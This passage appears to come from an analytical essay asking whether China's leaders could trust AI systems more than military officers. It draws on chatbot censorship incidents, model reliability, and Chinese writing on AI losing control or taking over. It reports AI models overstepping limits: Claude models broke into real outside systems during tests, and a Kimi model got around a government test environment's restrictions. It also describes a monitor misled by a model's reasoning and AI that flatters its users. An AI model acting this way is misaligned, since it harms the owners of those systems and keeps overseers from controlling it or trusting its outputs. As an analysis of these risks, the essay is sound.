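Tencent withdrew two chatbots: BabyQ, which it had developed with the Beijing company Turing Robot, and Microsoft's XiaoBing. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether "such corrupt and incapable politics" could last, according to International Business Times' *Anti-government messages lead to deactivation of Chinese chatbots*. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, reported that when XiaoBing was asked about the "China dream", one of Xi's slogans, it said its dream was to go to America. BabyQ also called for democracy and defined a patriot as someone who still wanted to be Chinese despite corruption, rising taxes and growing oppression.

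These quotations come largely from screenshots that users posted online. A user can ask a question many times and post only a scandalous answer, so the screenshots don't show how often the bots gave such answers.

Tencent said that outside companies provided the bots and that the service would return after "improvements". Coco Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, could not establish whether the company had censored itself or followed a government order. No account mentions BabyQ breaking an instruction about politics, and its owners seem not to have known what it would say.

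Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party* quotes Zhang Jinjun, an internet entrepreneur in Shenzhen. He thought the bot had probably learned from data outside the government's controls and from the people who chatted with it, which is plausible. He also thought that a machine talking to a million people would be likely to arrive at universal values such as freedom and democracy, which is much more doubtful. A bot that learns from what people type can repeat their complaints about corruption without having concluded anything, and it would repeat praise of the ruler if enough of them typed that instead.

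### Written rules and learned behaviour

In a fixed program, every reply follows from a rule that somebody wrote. One rule might be to answer any message containing the words "Communist Party" with "Let's talk about something else". A censor can read that rule and know what the program will do. But the program follows the rule's wording, not its purpose, so the rule doesn't apply when a user asks about "the people in charge".

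Engineers train a model on a very large number of examples instead of writing its replies. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output resembles the examples. The model can then answer questions its makers never thought of. They want it for that ability, but it also means they can't list its answers in advance. The model contains no line about the Party that a censor could delete. Engineers can train it further on approved answers or add a fixed filter that blocks certain words, but both methods only make forbidden answers rarer.

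Even if forbidden answers become rarer, they may still be too common for the Party. QQ had more than 800 million users in 2017. If a tenth of them sent a bot one message a day, and it gave a forbidden answer once in a million replies, they would still receive about 80 forbidden answers every day. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Beijing formalized rules for chatbots that it had developed with AI companies, but still feared that the chatbots' answers could lead people to question Party rule.

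An army would give its machines fewer orders, but a failure could do much more harm. The earlier comparison with an officer used a hypothetical machine that obeyed 99 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine was at least that reliable, its owner would have to see it obey about 300 test orders in a row. For 99.9 per cent, he would need about 3,000. Even then, the result would apply only to orders and conditions like those in the tests.

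Military orders also need interpreting. The earlier order to hold a harbour, for example, did not cover a hospital ship. A fixed program will treat the ship according to a rule that somebody may have written years earlier without considering such a case. A trained model can weigh the circumstances, but then some of the officer's discretion passes to it. Beijing could ask either an officer or a model beforehand how they understood the order, but the model's answer might be a poor guide to what it would later do.

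### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese specialists have written a good deal about whether such systems deserve trust. Bresnick studied 59 articles on obstacles to military AI, drawn from a set of 130 published in Chinese journals from 2020 to 2022. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defence industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16.

Few of these experts' doubts about trusting AI in war are about disobedience. Of the 20 examples Bresnick gives, eight are about explainability (whether people can find out why a system produced a given result) and four are about predictability. Only two are about whether people can control the system, and they rest on one article about crimes involving AI weapons and another about regulating such weapons under the law of war. So these experts fear that machines will do the job badly, which is roughly the doubt about officers expressed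 in the "Five Incapables."

The study is only indirect evidence of what Party leaders think, and Bresnick does not claim that the articles' authors have any influence. He found the articles by searching for AI together with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", which probably favours authors who worry about danger. One article, about the US Army's adoption of AI, is a source for five of the 20 examples, and its author may just have been describing the Americans.

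Some of the doubts are also out of date. Authors complained that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true of the best systems. They also complained that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in a war, and that complaint is still valid.

Specialists at the Academy of Military Science had raised a more dramatic fear in 2019, that AI might develop a "subjective consciousness" and improve itself until, in Metcalf's translation, machines were "controlling society or even enslaving humanity". The four other ethical concerns in their article were more ordinary, such as who would be accountable if a weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake, and whether commercial AI systems might leak data about PLA personnel. The fear of AI taking control wouldn't stop anyone from buying software to plan supply routes, but it shows that PLA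 researchers could publish the idea that a machine might one day have aims of its own.

In January 2025 Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng raised the question of control in PLA Daily itself. Both worked at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations, which had also produced the virtual commander. Hu, a former major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system, so he knew military software well when he raised his doubts.

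Rong and Hu wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. They asked whether people could truly control a powerful AGI, citing the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had said he knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. They also described a dilemma in which AGI would deter enemies much less if people kept the right to fire, but machines would decide who lives and dies if people handed it over. They mentioned research in which language models playing war games suddenly launched nuclear attacks.

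They concluded that AI must remain under human control but also wanted the PLA to prioritize preparing for AGI. They did not suggest that AGI would obey orders better than officers do. But they were asking about machines more capable than people, so a leader could share their fears and still trust a much simpler machine.

Civilian officials have written similar fears into policy. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a 2024 framework produced under China's cyberspace regulator did not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control. In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say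 over an agent's decisions. It is unclear whether the PLA follows anything similar, but these documents make it hard to believe that China's leaders assume AI will obey.

### Machines that exceeded their instructions

Several incidents in 2026 gave them more reason for doubt. In September Anthropic, an American AI company, published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models kept to their assigned task, but they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and acted recklessly to finish it. When Anthropic later replayed parts of one case, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if given immediately before its next step,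 but only 40 per cent of the time if given three steps earlier. Newer models did better in a simulated version of that case, though they still took harmful actions at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cases. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times.

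These were general-purpose models, and Anthropic's models had been told to attack something, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a PLA system would go wrong, but they do suggest how it might. An officer who behaved like the Claude models would be overzealous rather than disloyal. A ruler who feared that his officers would find excuses not to attack might welcome such a machine. But if he had ordered his forces to blockade an island without firing on American ships, he would need the machine to obey the ban on firing as reliably as the order to blockade.

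### Agreeing with the wrong person

Software can also be too agreeable. In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI that flatters its users. Generative AI was spreading rapidly into command and control, intelligence assessment and war games at the time, according to Liu Zhen. *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article in Global Policy, describes the same risk in the decision-support systems that armies use for targeting and planning.

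The substitution claim depends partly on who uses the software. In a brigade headquarters, the user would be an officer, not Xi, so software that obeys its user may serve someone Beijing distrusts. If a brigade commander privately thinks an attack is hopeless and asks whether he should wait for better weather, a flattering system may give him reasons to wait, which he can then send to Beijing as the computer's advice.

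Training a model to agree with the Party instead would create a different problem. Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, warns that PLA intelligence analysis could become less objective if it relies on models built to conform to Party ideology. If Xi wanted to know whether people in Taiwan would resist a landing, a model trained to avoid politically unwelcome answers might predict that most of them would not, and he would be no better off than if he had asked a frightened general. BabyQ was unsuitable as a spokesman for the Party, but an intelligence service must sometimes give its leaders answers they dislike.

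### Dependable enough

A leader only needs a machine to be more dependable than the officer it would replace, not to obey every time. Officers are also shaped by training, and nobody can fully specify their behaviour either. No army can give a general 3,000 test orders before appointing him. If a model fails its tests, engineers can retrain it and test it again, whereas a general who survives a purge may learn mainly to hide his opinions.

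Narrow systems can be fairly predictable. The Chinese authors whose work Bresnick read thought AI was best suited to specific tasks with clear requirements and boundaries. A ship's defensive gun requires little interpretation of sensor data if it fires only at objects approaching faster than any airliner can fly. Engineers can also put fixed limits around a trained model. For example, image-recognition software might pick out enemy ships, while separately written code prevents the weapon from firing outside a certain area or after a certain hour. The software might still mistake a ferry for a destroyer, but the weapon could fire on the ferry only within those limits.

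Such limits depend on the people who install them. Anthropic's tests were supposed to run without an internet connection, but a mistake gave them one. A second AI system could watch the first, but one kind of monitor Anthropic tried would have missed the most serious of the incidents, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Narrow machines are also of limited use for replacing commanders. A machine that shoots down incoming missiles replaces a gunner or an operator. Much of a brigade commander's work involves cases that no rule covers, so a machine that replaced him would have to be more general and therefore harder to predict. The second link is strongest for weapons and weakest for high command, where the Party's doubts about loyalty are best documented.

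Identical copies of the same software add another risk, because they can all fail at once. If each commander of the invented theatre command's 216 missile batteries had a 10 per cent chance of failing to fire, independently of the others, about 22 batteries would fail on an average day, and all of them would almost never fail on the same day. If software with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the order replaced the commanders, the average would fall to about two batteries a day. But every copy would misread the order in the same way, so all 216 batteries would fire on 99 days out of 100 and none would fire on the remaining day.

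Officers can also fail together, as in Madagascar, but a mutiny has to spread from person to person. Using different software in different batteries would make a total failure less likely, though the leader would then have to trust more engineers. He would choose the software if he looked only at the average, but he might keep the officers if he could win the war without 22 of his 216 batteries but not if all of them failed.
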